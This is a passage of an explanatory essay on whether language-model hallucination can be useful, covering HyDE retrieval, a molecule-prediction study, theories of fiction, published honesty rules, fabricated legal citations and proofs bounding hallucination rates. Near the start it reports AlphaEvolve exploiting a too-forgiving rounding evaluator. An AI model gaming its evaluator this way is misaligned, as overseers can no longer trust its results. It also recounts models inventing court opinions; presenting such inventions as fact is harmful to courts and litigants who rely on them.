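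These searches can also exploit flaws in their evaluators. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It sometimes exploited loopholes, such as an evaluator that was too forgiving about rounding. The researchers had to write stricter evaluators, much as Wicky's team needed a second predictor.

The strictest test available for proofs is a proof checker such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. After people translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, into Lean, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six. Somebody always has to confirm that the Lean statement of a theorem matches the intended one, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A model can waste computing time on false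 steps, but Lean rejects any proof that contains one.

### Invented passages that find real ones

In search, an invented text can be useful even when it is false. Many search engines use encoders like those in Marín's experiments, which place similar texts close together. But a question and its answer can look quite different, and training an encoder to match them usually takes many examples that people have labelled.

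Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, avoided the labels with a method called hypothetical document embeddings, or HyDE:

1. A language model writes N passages that answer the question. They may well contain errors.
2. An encoder f turns each passage d and the question q into lists of numbers, and the program averages them: v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1).
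3. The program returns the real documents whose own lists are most similar to v.

If someone asks when a bridge opened, an invented passage may give the wrong year, but it will probably also mention the engineer, the span and the opening ceremony, as real articles about the bridge do. Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to lose the false details when it compresses the passage. Marín's encoders failed to distinguish "Sydney" from "Canberra", and HyDE benefits from this weakness because even if a passage names the wrong city, its embedding will still be close to those of the right documents.

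Gao and colleagues tested HyDE on two sets of web searches from 2019 and 2020. The scores below are nDCG@10, which is higher when a program puts the most relevant documents at the top of its first ten results. A score of 100 means the order is the best possible.

| Method | 2019 searches | 2020 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| The encoder Contriever alone | 44.5 | 42.1 |
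| HyDE with the same encoder | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Contriever after training on labelled examples | 62.1 | 63.2 |

HyDE came close to the trained encoder without using any labelled examples for search. It also helped in Swahili, Korean, Japanese and Bengali, though keyword matching was still slightly better in Bengali.

The gains probably come from the accurate parts of the generated passages. On the 2019 searches, HyDE scored 61.3 with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, 53.8 with a 52-billion model and 48.9 with an 11-billion model. Smaller models generally make more errors, so if errors helped, their passages should work better. When HyDE used the trained encoder instead, passages from the smallest model lowered the encoder's score from 62.1 to 60.2, while GPT-3's raised it to 67.4.

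Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) checked this more directly in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, with tests where a program must find evidence for or against a claim. On average, invented passages consistently improved the search only when they contained sentences that the real evidence supported. In those cases the model may have been recalling the evidence from its training text. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) replaces invented passages with real documents that a language model judges relevant, and uses those to refine the search.

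HyDE doesn't really test its inventions either. It discards them and shows the user only real documents. This is a good safeguard against reading something made up, but if the collection contains nothing relevant, it still returns whatever is closest.

### Invented descriptions of molecules

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, make the bolder claim that hallucinated text can improve a model's predictions about possible drugs. They asked seven language models yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether one inhibits HIV or can pass from the blood into the brain. The models received each molecule as a SMILES string, a line of symbols that represents its atoms and bonds. Aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. In some runs, the prompt also included a language model's description of the molecule, written from the string.

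These descriptions contained a lot of invented detail. Yuan and colleagues scored how consistent the descriptions were with reference descriptions from MolT5, a program trained to describe molecules. The specialised model ChemLLM scored 21%, and the others scored between 7% and 14%. These scores are only a rough guide to falsehood, because MolT5 can be wrong and a description scores lower if it includes true details that MolT5 left out.

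The researchers measured the predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates a random molecule with the property above a random one without it. Guessing would score 50%. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 41.7% to 57.5% with descriptions by Llama-3. Falcon3-Mamba-7B rose from 44.1% to 53.7% with descriptions by GPT-4o, and did better with them than with accurate information from the chemical database PubChem. The main results pair each of the seven models with three sources of descriptions, and the descriptions beat the bare string in 12 of the 21 pairings.

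The averages across all seven models, calculated from those results, are less impressive.

| What the prompt adds to the SMILES string | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.6% |
| A description by MolT5 | 50.1% |
| A description by a general or chemical language model | 52.7% |
| Facts from PubChem | 58.3% |

True information from PubChem helped about four times as much as the descriptions, which were often invented, even though Yuan and colleagues chose the three sources whose descriptions helped most. PubChem's text includes the compound's name, so some models may have recognised a familiar drug. Only Falcon3-Mamba did better with invented descriptions than with PubChem's facts.

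The starting scores are a bigger problem. Four of the seven models scored below 50%, worse than guessing, when given only the string. Those four produced ten of the twelve improvements, while the three models that started above 50% improved in two of their nine pairings. Almost any text that disturbed a model's answers could push a below-chance score up towards 50%, whether the text was true, false or about something else. This can't explain every result, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 57.5%, but it could explain much of the pattern.

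To find out whether falsehood helps, the researchers would need at least two other comparisons. One is a description of a different molecule, matched for length, to show the effect of extra text alone. The other is the same description with its errors corrected. The three baselines include neither. The study's temperature experiment comes closest to such a test, because raising the temperature made the descriptions less factual. Performance changed by less than three points, with no steady trend, so adding more falsehood seems to have made little difference.

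Yuan and colleagues also collected 18,872 "beneficial hallucinations", descriptions that led Falcon3-Mamba to a correct answer with more confidence than any baseline did. They found that 85% of these misdescribed the molecule's structure, and suggest that such errors make the model consider useful alternatives. But this count can be high even when the model has learned nothing about which molecules work. On the HIV question, 83.5% of Llama-3's descriptions counted as beneficial, yet Falcon3-Mamba's ROC-AUC with those descriptions was 47.8%. Few molecules in the HIV data are active, so text that made the model more likely to answer "no" would produce many confident correct answers.

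A related trick, the null-shot prompt, raises the same doubt. It tells a model to use examples that are not there, and the archive researchers borrowed it. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) found that the prompt raised one Gemini model's score on a set of mathematical questions by 44.6% relative to a plain prompt. The same model's score on trivia fell by 64%, probably because it often refused to answer without the examples. GPT-4 Turbo mostly did slightly worse, and much worse on two tests of common sense. PaLM 2 improved on several multiple-choice tests even though it tended to reply with a single character and wrote out no imaginary examples, so the wording of the prompt may have helped by itself.

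The molecule study also never checks a description before it influences the prediction, though this step is supposed to make fabrication safe. The researchers could score the predictions because laboratories had already tested the molecules, but a chemist with a new molecule would have no result to compare with the prediction and would have to run the experiment anyway.

### Where no good test exists

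A language model can produce a thousand business plans, diagnoses or theories of history as easily as a thousand programs, but few such plans, diagnoses or theories come with an evaluator. A business may take years to fail, and its plan may not be the cause. Testing a diagnosis may involve a treatment that harms the patient. In these cases c or H in the formula is large, and making proposals easier to generate reduces neither.

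A second language model is an inexpensive way to test the first one's output, and it may work if the two make different mistakes. But in the archive experiment most models failed on the same events, and models that share a misconception will let it through, so an answer like "Sydney" could get through several rounds of review.

The user may also not know that the output needs testing. Someone who asks ChatGLM about CCCC formulas wants an explanation, and is told what the letters "typically" stand for. A chemist might treat this as a proposal, but a student will probably write it down as fact. The protein designers never had this problem, because everyone involved knew that a design was only a candidate.

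In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that nobody can yet check. They had language models generate 32,400 new scientific concepts in three technical fields, and distinguished "creative synthesis" from "groundless fabrication". About 4.7% of the concepts counted as creative synthesis, a finding that held across models and fields. In a separate experiment, models came close to some concepts that scientists introduced after the models' training ended. This is a sensible way to test a generator, much like hiding known events in an archive, but it gives little evidence about whether any particular new concept is right.

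A share of 4.7% would be excellent for a program search. Here it comes to about 1,500 of 32,400 concepts. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 32,400 would need 5,400 hours, more than two and a half years of full-time work, to find the 1,500 interesting ones, which would still need testing.

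## The case against: a story is not a false statement

Critics of "useful hallucination" argue that a model isn't hallucinating if everyone involved knows it is making something up. When a program proposes a protein, or a historian asks a model for ten possibilities, nobody mistakes the unsupported content for fact. The critics conclude that the usefulness of such inventions is no reason to tolerate errors that people believe.

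Oliver Bown, a researcher in art and design at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar argument in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. He was responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had claimed that hallucinations were good because GPT's strength lay in its creativity. Bown replies that people are rather good at being creative without getting their facts wrong.

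Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that began "Development and the". The model correctly supplied "Baldwin Effect", then added a made-up subtitle, "Evolution by Any Other Name?", which is the title of someone else's paper on evolution. Downing might have liked the subtitle as a suggestion if he had been looking for one, but Bown was asking for the paper's actual title.

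According to Bown, creative work combines generating ideas with evaluating them. People in a brainstorming session aim for quantity and judge the ideas later, but they don't believe every idea in the meantime. Bown agrees that language models are powerful generators of ideas when a discerning person evaluates what they produce, but rejects the suggestion that being wrong about facts is part of the talent.

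*AI Hallucinations*, an O'Reilly essay, contains a good example of what Bown objects to. A programmer asked ChatGPT to explain a piece of software, and the explanation was excellent except that it mentioned a feature the programming language didn't have. The essay treats this as a form of creativity and compares it to Charles Dickens imagining David Copperfield. But Dickens's readers knew they were reading a novel, while the programmer wanted to know how existing code worked. The same invention could have been a good answer if the programmer had asked which features the language ought to have.

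This objection does not refute the essay's main proposal, which is that developers might train a model to invent well, with a sense of literary history and style, because such a model would not need to misdescribe anyone's software.

### Fiction as pretence

A novelist writes hundreds of sentences that look like statements and knows that most of them are untrue, but isn't lying. In "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), John Searle explained this by examining what assertion requires. People who assert something commit themselves to its truth, and they should believe it and be able to give evidence for it.

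Searle compared a newspaper report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. If the report is false, the journalist has made a mistake, and if she never believed it, she has lied. Neither criticism applies to Murdoch, who is only pretending to make assertions. She isn't trying to fool anyone, because writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments.

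Searle also argued that nothing in the wording of a text makes it fiction. The sentence about Ann Tolley keeping her father's accounts was the same in the biography and the short story, so a detector given only the sentence can't distinguish an error from fiction. The same point counts against Sui and colleagues' use of narrativity scores, because a reply that reads like a story may still be a false statement, such as the chatbot's claim to be a tired nurse.

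David Lewis, in "Truth in Fiction" (1978), asked how a statement can be true in a story and false outside it. His answer starts by adding a silent prefix. "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is false as a claim about London's residents, but "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true. Lewis then had to explain which statements are true after the prefix, since stories leave most things out. On his first full analysis, "In story S, P" is true if

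- there is a possible world where somebody tells S as known fact and P is true, and
- that world is more like ours than any world where somebody tells S as known fact and P is false.

So Holmes lives nearer to Paddington station than to Waterloo, because the nearest worlds in which someone tells his adventures as fact have the same map of London. (In another version, Lewis replaced the real world with the world as the author's community believed it to be.)

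An invented precedent in a legal brief differs from a dragon in a story because the lawyer presents the precedent as fact and asks the court to act on it. A reader can add "in the story" to a sentence about the dragon and get a true statement, but this doesn't work for the precedent because there is no story.

Searle's theory depends on what the author intends, and it isn't obvious that language models intend anything. Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) avoids this problem by treating works of fiction as props in games of make-believe, like tree stumps that children agree to count as bears. Once they have agreed, a stump hidden in a thicket is a bear in the game even if nobody has found it. In Walton's theory, something is fictional if players are to imagine it under the rules of the game.

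Walton considers cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story. No author has pretended anything, yet people can read the cracks as a story and enjoy it. By the same reasoning, a language model's text can count as fiction even if the model has no mind, as long as a request or some other context sets up the game of make-believe and the reader knows about it.

### Two questions to ask of an invention

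These theories suggest testing invented content by asking whether the task permits the invention and whether the text presents it to the reader as fact. Inventions that the task permits usually aren't presented as fact, because people who ask for a story expect one, but both questions are worth asking.

| Invention | Does the task permit it? | Does the text present it as fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
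| The hoard in a dragon story | Yes | No | Licensed invention |
| Dialogue in a historical novel | Yes | No, as long as readers know that it is a novel | Licensed invention |
| A marked hypothesis | Yes, if the user asked for possibilities | No, only as something that may be true | A proposal to check |
| A court decision cited in a legal brief | No | Yes | Hallucination |

Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story, and the model writes that a dragon called Orla keeps nine hundred clocks under a hill. The clocks do not exist, but reading about them harms no one.

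The novel is a slightly harder case. Tolley's account books record that she bought a retiring widow's stock in 1843, but nobody wrote down what the two women said. A novelist can have them haggle, and readers will generally understand that the words are invented, though they may well believe the prices or the description of the street. If the book has an afterword about the real Ann Tolley, readers will rightly take it as history, so an invented conversation there would fail the test.

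A writer who says "Tolley may have kept her father's accounts" claims only that the idea fits the evidence. That claim can still be wrong, for example if a document shows that her father died before she was born. A user who had asked for a biography without guesses wouldn't want the sentence, but it wouldn't mislead anyone.

The invented court decision fails on both counts. A lawyer who asks for precedents wants real ones, and a citation with a court, volume and page number implies that the reader can look it up. The same citation would be fine in a courtroom thriller.

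Even when a task permits invention, the response can also misrepresent what it invented. Bown describes a supermarket app that suggested original recipes for the items in customers' baskets. One recipe, for "aromatic water mix", would have produced chlorine gas, and the app recommended it as a refreshing drink. Customers wanted something new, so the app was allowed to invent a recipe. But a recipe implies that the result is safe to consume, and the task did not permit the app to invent that claim. The test therefore works better when applied to each claim than to a whole response.

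The test doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. A summary program added the year to its summary of an article about a London election. The year was correct, but the addition was still unlicensed and presented as fact, and a reader who had only the article couldn't have known whether it was right.

### How fiction can go wrong

There are always limits to what an author may invent. Searle pointed out that if Holmes and Watson go from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle has blundered, even though neither man existed. A realistic novel shouldn't have Tolley leave Norwich by train in 1843, because the city had no railway until 1844, though a fairy tale could. Searle thought that author and reader have a kind of contract about how closely a story must match the real world, and that its terms depend partly on the genre.

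Stories can also contradict themselves. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and his leg in another. This was a technical problem for Lewis, since no possible world matches an inconsistent story. He proposed making the smallest changes that would restore consistency, then counting as true whatever holds in all the repaired versions. Here one version has a shoulder wound and the other has a leg wound, so it is true that Watson has a wound, but there is no fact about where it is.

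Users who ask for fiction often add their own restrictions. Suppose a game studio gives a model a fact sheet stating that its character Orla lost a wing in a war and can't fly, and the model writes a chapter in which she flies across a lake. Her flight is no more false about the real world than the rest of the chapter, but it contradicts the sheet. Fiction has less need to be factual, but most of the requirement to be faithful to the user's material still applies.

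This weakens the claim that creative writing requires hallucination. Creative writing does require invention, which the studio asked for. But when a chapter departs from the fact sheet, the studio has to rewrite it, just as an editor has to correct a news summary that departs from its article. Some authors contradict themselves on purpose, for example to make a narrator unreliable, but an inconsistency about a wing is rarely deliberate.

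### The rules that developers publish

Anthropic draws a similar line in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models and is used in training them. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. The rules don't forbid performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that playing devil's advocate or another character counts as performative. He makes similar exceptions in everyday life, such as for the board game Diplomacy, where the players have agreed that they may deceive one another.

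Anthropic's distinction is close to Searle's but stricter. Searle's novelist only has to pretend without intending to deceive, whereas an assertion is performative only if the other person knows it isn't sincere. The stricter requirement seems wise for a chatbot, because users can't inspect its intentions.

It still leaves out people who aren't in the conversation. If a shopkeeper asks Claude for a glowing review by an imaginary customer and then posts it online, Claude and the shopkeeper know the review is fiction, but its readers don't. Anthropic handles requests like this under its rules on harm rather than honesty. Under the two-question test, the review is licensed while it stays in the chat and becomes a false statement when the shopkeeper posts it.

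OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, its rules for its models, several times. The latest edition, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, includes honesty and transparency as one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

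OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its principles by who can set them aside. In the October 2025 edition, the rule against lying was at the user level, meaning that users could explicitly override it. A user could ask ChatGPT for a lie, which leaves room for stories and role-play, but a company building a product on the model could not order it to lie to the user. This makes sense if fiction is a game that its audience has to join knowingly.

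According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user can invite invention without meaning to. For instance, a student who asks what a misremembered technical term means would want to hear that the term doesn't seem to exist.

Published rules are not evidence of how models behave. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly. Many hallucinations may also fall outside honesty rules. Someone who sincerely gives the wrong birthday isn't lying, and a model that gives one with no internal sign that it is guessing may not be lying either. The two-question test is simpler to apply here because it depends on what the user asked for and what the reader receives, so nobody has to find out what the model knew.

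### The defenders' reply

Bown gives defenders some of their best material. Since a language model predicts plausible text and has no built-in step for checking that text against the world, Bown suggests it might be better to say that "everything GPT does is a hallucination". If so, the dragon's clocks and Downing's subtitle came from the same process. Defenders can argue that the critics' distinction is about how people use the text and doesn't help developers decide what to change in the model.

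The premise is mostly right, since a model picks one probable word after another whether it is writing a novel or a legal brief. But the same process can respond differently to different situations. For example, the refusal circuit that Anthropic found in Claude reacts differently to familiar and unfamiliar names. Current models can also search for a source before they answer, which the model Bown described often couldn't do.

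A model's ability to write good stories doesn't make its false statements any better. People write novels and forge cheques with the same pens, and the novels don't improve the forgeries. A careful defender of confabulation would agree, but say that the novels are a reason to keep the pens. That argument is fair if developers can't suppress false statements without also weakening invention. Showing that they can't would take evidence about how models respond to training, because the fact that one program produces both kinds of text doesn't establish it.

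Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that many requests don't make clear what the model may invent. For example, a museum might ask for exhibition ideas about Victorian shopkeepers, and the model might suggest displaying Tolley's shop sign, which it says is in the castle's storeroom. The museum wanted new ideas, so the model was free to invent the display, but a curator could waste a morning looking for a sign that isn't there.

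In role-play, the user's purpose can change without the wording changing. Suppose a user asks a model to play a ship's doctor in the 1850s and, an hour later, asks what to put on a burn. Goose grease might be a fine answer if the question is part of the story, but it would be a bad one if the user had just burned themselves on a stove.

Requests for documents can be just as ambiguous. "Write a sample brief opposing a motion to dismiss" might come from a law student who wants to see the format and doesn't mind made-up cases, or from someone who plans to file the brief in court. Reconstructions of the past are harder still, since the user wants the model to go beyond the records but stay close to them.

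In *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Ted Selker distinguishes confabulations, which fill the spaces between known things with plausible connecting stories, from fantasies, which are possibilities in an imaginary world. Selker thinks users often cause a model's mistakes through the tone they ask it to adopt. A request for a confident, persuasive answer may well discourage the model from marking a guess with words like "may have". Selker recommends treating the output like a story a friend tells in a bar, and checking it before passing it on.

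This advice works for people who know that they may be reading a story. Someone who types a question into a search engine hasn't asked for a story or chosen a tone, and may not realise that a language model wrote the answer at the top of the page.

The distinction between a story and a false statement holds even though some cases are unclear. In those cases, a model sometimes has to guess what the user wants, and some wrong guesses do more harm than others. If the museum's model marks the shop sign as imaginary when the curator already knew, the curator reads a few unnecessary words. If it doesn't mark the sign and the curator didn't know, the museum gets false information. As Mowshowitz describes it, the new Model Spec calls for the model to cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and to ask for clarification when it needs to.

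Caution also has drawbacks. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog objected to a draft rule that would forbid a model by default to say anything untrue, arguing that it would rule out fiction. The draft had an exception for users who clearly ask for untruths, but the reader doubted that this would fully solve the problem. A model that put a disclaimer after every line of a dragon story would certainly be a poor storyteller. In most cases, it seems enough to mark claims about real people, places and documents and leave purely fictional content unmarked.

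### Invented cases in real courts

Lawyers have produced the best-documented examples of invention passing as fact. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT to look for precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, reports that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged these, the passenger's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that Judge Kevin Castel observed that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned two lawyers in 2023.

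The fake opinions were elaborate, and Sui and colleagues might reasonably see a narrative impulse in them. The model had no precedent to cite, so it invented one that suited the argument. That skill would be useful to a novelist, but here the court sanctioned the lawyers, and the judge and the other side had to spend time on cases that did not exist.

Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, and they are probably the least able to tell that a citation is wrong.

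Invented content can mislead professionals too. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. A few days earlier, Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

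The problem may be easing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. But the recent figures will probably rise, because cases take time to reach him. If the quarterly counts cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the estimate from last December. Additions on that scale could shrink the decline considerably.

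Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". He is surely right relative to the enormous number of documents that courts receive. But the database includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a court then mentioned, so its count is a minimum. It also provides little information about advice that never reaches a judge, as when a tenant decides not to sue because a chatbot cited a made-up rule.

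These figures show what can happen when an invention is used outside the setting that would have made it harmless. They also cast doubt on any defence that relies on the reader's good sense, since the readers in *Mata* were trained lawyers who could have checked the real records. But they are not a fair argument against everyone who defends confabulation. Sui and colleagues accept that false answers do harm in law, and nobody in the debate recommends fake precedents.

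Wholly invented cases are the easiest to catch, because anyone can search for them in a database of court records. Charlotin also tracks subtler errors, which Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, lists as false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases and reliance on outdated ones. A search will confirm that a misquoted case exists, but someone has to read the opinion to find out that the judge never wrote the quoted sentence. Even specialised research tools that retrieve real documents before answering have made mistakes in 17% to 33% of their responses, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though newer tools may do better.

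## Mathematical results on error and variety

Nobody defends fake precedents, but one could argue that developers can't eliminate them without losing something valuable. Several mathematical proofs seem to support this argument. They are sound, but they define error differently and reach different conclusions about what a model would have to give up to avoid it.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. Its example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences like this one will nearly always write something false.

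The proof concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to language models. If a model is calibrated, the statements that it generates with any given probability, such as one in a million each, have that same frequency on average in the kind of text it learned from. Calibration in this sense depends on how often a model writes things, not on how sure it sounds.

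The other factor is the share of facts missing from the training text. Statisticians estimate this by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method dating back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has about a one in five chance of being a species new to her.

Lunches that aren't in the training text will keep appearing in new text, so a calibrated model has to give unseen lunches roughly the right total probability. But it can't distinguish the ones that happened from the far more numerous ones that didn't, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

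Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

h ≥ m − c − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where h is the share of the model's output that is hallucinated, m is the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document, c is the model's miscalibration (from 0 to 1), r is the ratio of true statements to false ones of the same kind, and n is the number of documents. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

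The result also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that each training document contains at most one fact, which is always true. These assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. A more restrictive condition, called regularity, is that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another, or likely to come up more often. For example, the condition fails if the text shows that someone eats the same lunch every day, because an unseen statement that they ate it on another day is then more likely to be true than one that names a different lunch.

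Suppose that a million documents each report a lunch, and 200,000 of those lunches appear in no other document, so m is 20%. Suppose also that there is one true report for every million plausible false ones. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, and a perfectly calibrated model has

h ≥ 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.193.

At least 19.3% of the lunches the model reports will be false. If its miscalibration were 0.15, the minimum would drop to about 4%, and at 0.2 the bound would no longer guarantee any false reports. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated program that hallucinates at a rate no higher than m, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum in general.

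The bound is useless for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term 3r/δ is then 300/364, or 0.82, and subtracting it from 20% puts the bound below zero. A later theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers this case, and also allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know". With N training examples and w wrong answers per question, its minimum error rate is m − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c, again with 99% confidence. If there are 100 million examples and 20% of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will get at least 18% wrong.

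Neither result explains every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent books and articles, since real ones usually appear in many places. Frequently cited court decisions presumably do too, so the bound is a weak explanation for many of the fake precedents.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered the questions it covers and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

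A program that keeps saying "I don't know" doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is badly calibrated. People who write about birthdays usually state them, so the program's answers don't match the frequencies in that text. This mismatch would be a defect in a phone keyboard, but it doesn't harm someone asking a factual question. The drawback of abstention is that a cautious model sometimes withholds an answer that would have been right.

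Most tests give developers little incentive to accept that drawback. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth may give partial credit. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions.

Say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability p expects to score p − k(1 − p) if it answers. This is above zero when

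p > k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for wrong answers at a 75% confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is still worthwhile, but with a penalty of 1 it loses 0.99 points on average.

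Changing the scoring in this way would not discourage storytelling. Kalai and colleagues say in passing that a model should avoid confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, such as when a user asks for fiction.

### New statements and false ones

A more recent result seems more favorable to the defenders of confabulation. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" for any output that does not appear in the training text. They use Kalai and Vempala's model of the world but drop the requirement that the language model be calibrated. They call innovation and hallucination "two sides of the same coin". A language model that hallucinates must be innovating, because the training text is all true, and they prove that one that innovates nearly always hallucinates too.

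They also prove a lower bound on how often a model that produces new statements must be wrong. Let g be the share of its output that is new, K the largest possible number of true statements, and U the number of statements missing from the training text. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least g(1 − K/(δU)). If K/U is one in a million and δ is 0.01, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the new output is false. Adding more training text doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

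This result would show that originality requires error only if regularity holds. If a model has no grounds for preferring one new statement to another, nearly all its new statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala give the counterexample of 17 < 124,398. Perhaps nobody had written that down before, but anyone who understands numbers can see that it is true. Das and Srivastava's framework does not account for this kind of knowledge, because it defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce.

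Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models, which choose each word by looking at the previous one to six, on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models then judged whether each output could be a review. The share of new outputs closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. Models this simple often write gibberish when they depart from their training text, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern ones. They suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. FunSearch's evaluator works in roughly this way.

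### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a program can keep producing new, valid output forever. In their game, an adversary and a program both know a list of possible languages. The list may be infinitely long, and each language is an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually showing every string in it. After each string, the program outputs one it hasn't seen, and it is never told whether its output was right. The program wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language.

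A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers instead of strings. The secret language is either all the whole numbers, including negative ones, or all those from some starting number upwards. Every possible language that contains 4 therefore also contains every whole number above 4. If the adversary has revealed 4, 9 and 6, the program can safely say 5, 7 or any other unseen number above 4, and it never has to find out which language the adversary chose.

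Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that identifying the language is impossible for most interesting lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating new strings from it is possible for every list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, their method considers a few more languages from the list and discards any that the examples rule out. It then keeps those that fit inside every surviving language earlier on the list, and outputs a new string from the last of them. Eventually the secret language is among those kept, and any kept languages after it lie inside it, so every output from then on is valid.

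Das and Srivastava's theorem seems to imply the opposite, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program is given the possible patterns, so it can use a few examples to infer something about strings it hasn't seen. In Kalai and Vempala's model, knowing what one person ate for lunch doesn't help predict what anyone else ate. New output leads to much more error when there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays or Ann Tolley's childhood, than when there is one.

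### Validity against breadth

Avoiding invalid output can reduce variety. In the number game, the program that only outputs numbers above the lowest it has seen cannot output −50 until the adversary has given a lower number, even if the language is all the integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same problem in their general method, which produces too much early on, including invalid strings, and may later produce an ever smaller part of the language. They asked whether this was unavoidable.

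Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that it usually is. They define two goals for a program that learns from random examples:

- Consistency means that, as the examples accumulate, the probability that the program can output anything invalid falls to zero. (They also count repeating an example as an error.)
- Breadth means that the probability that the program can output every unseen valid string rises to one.

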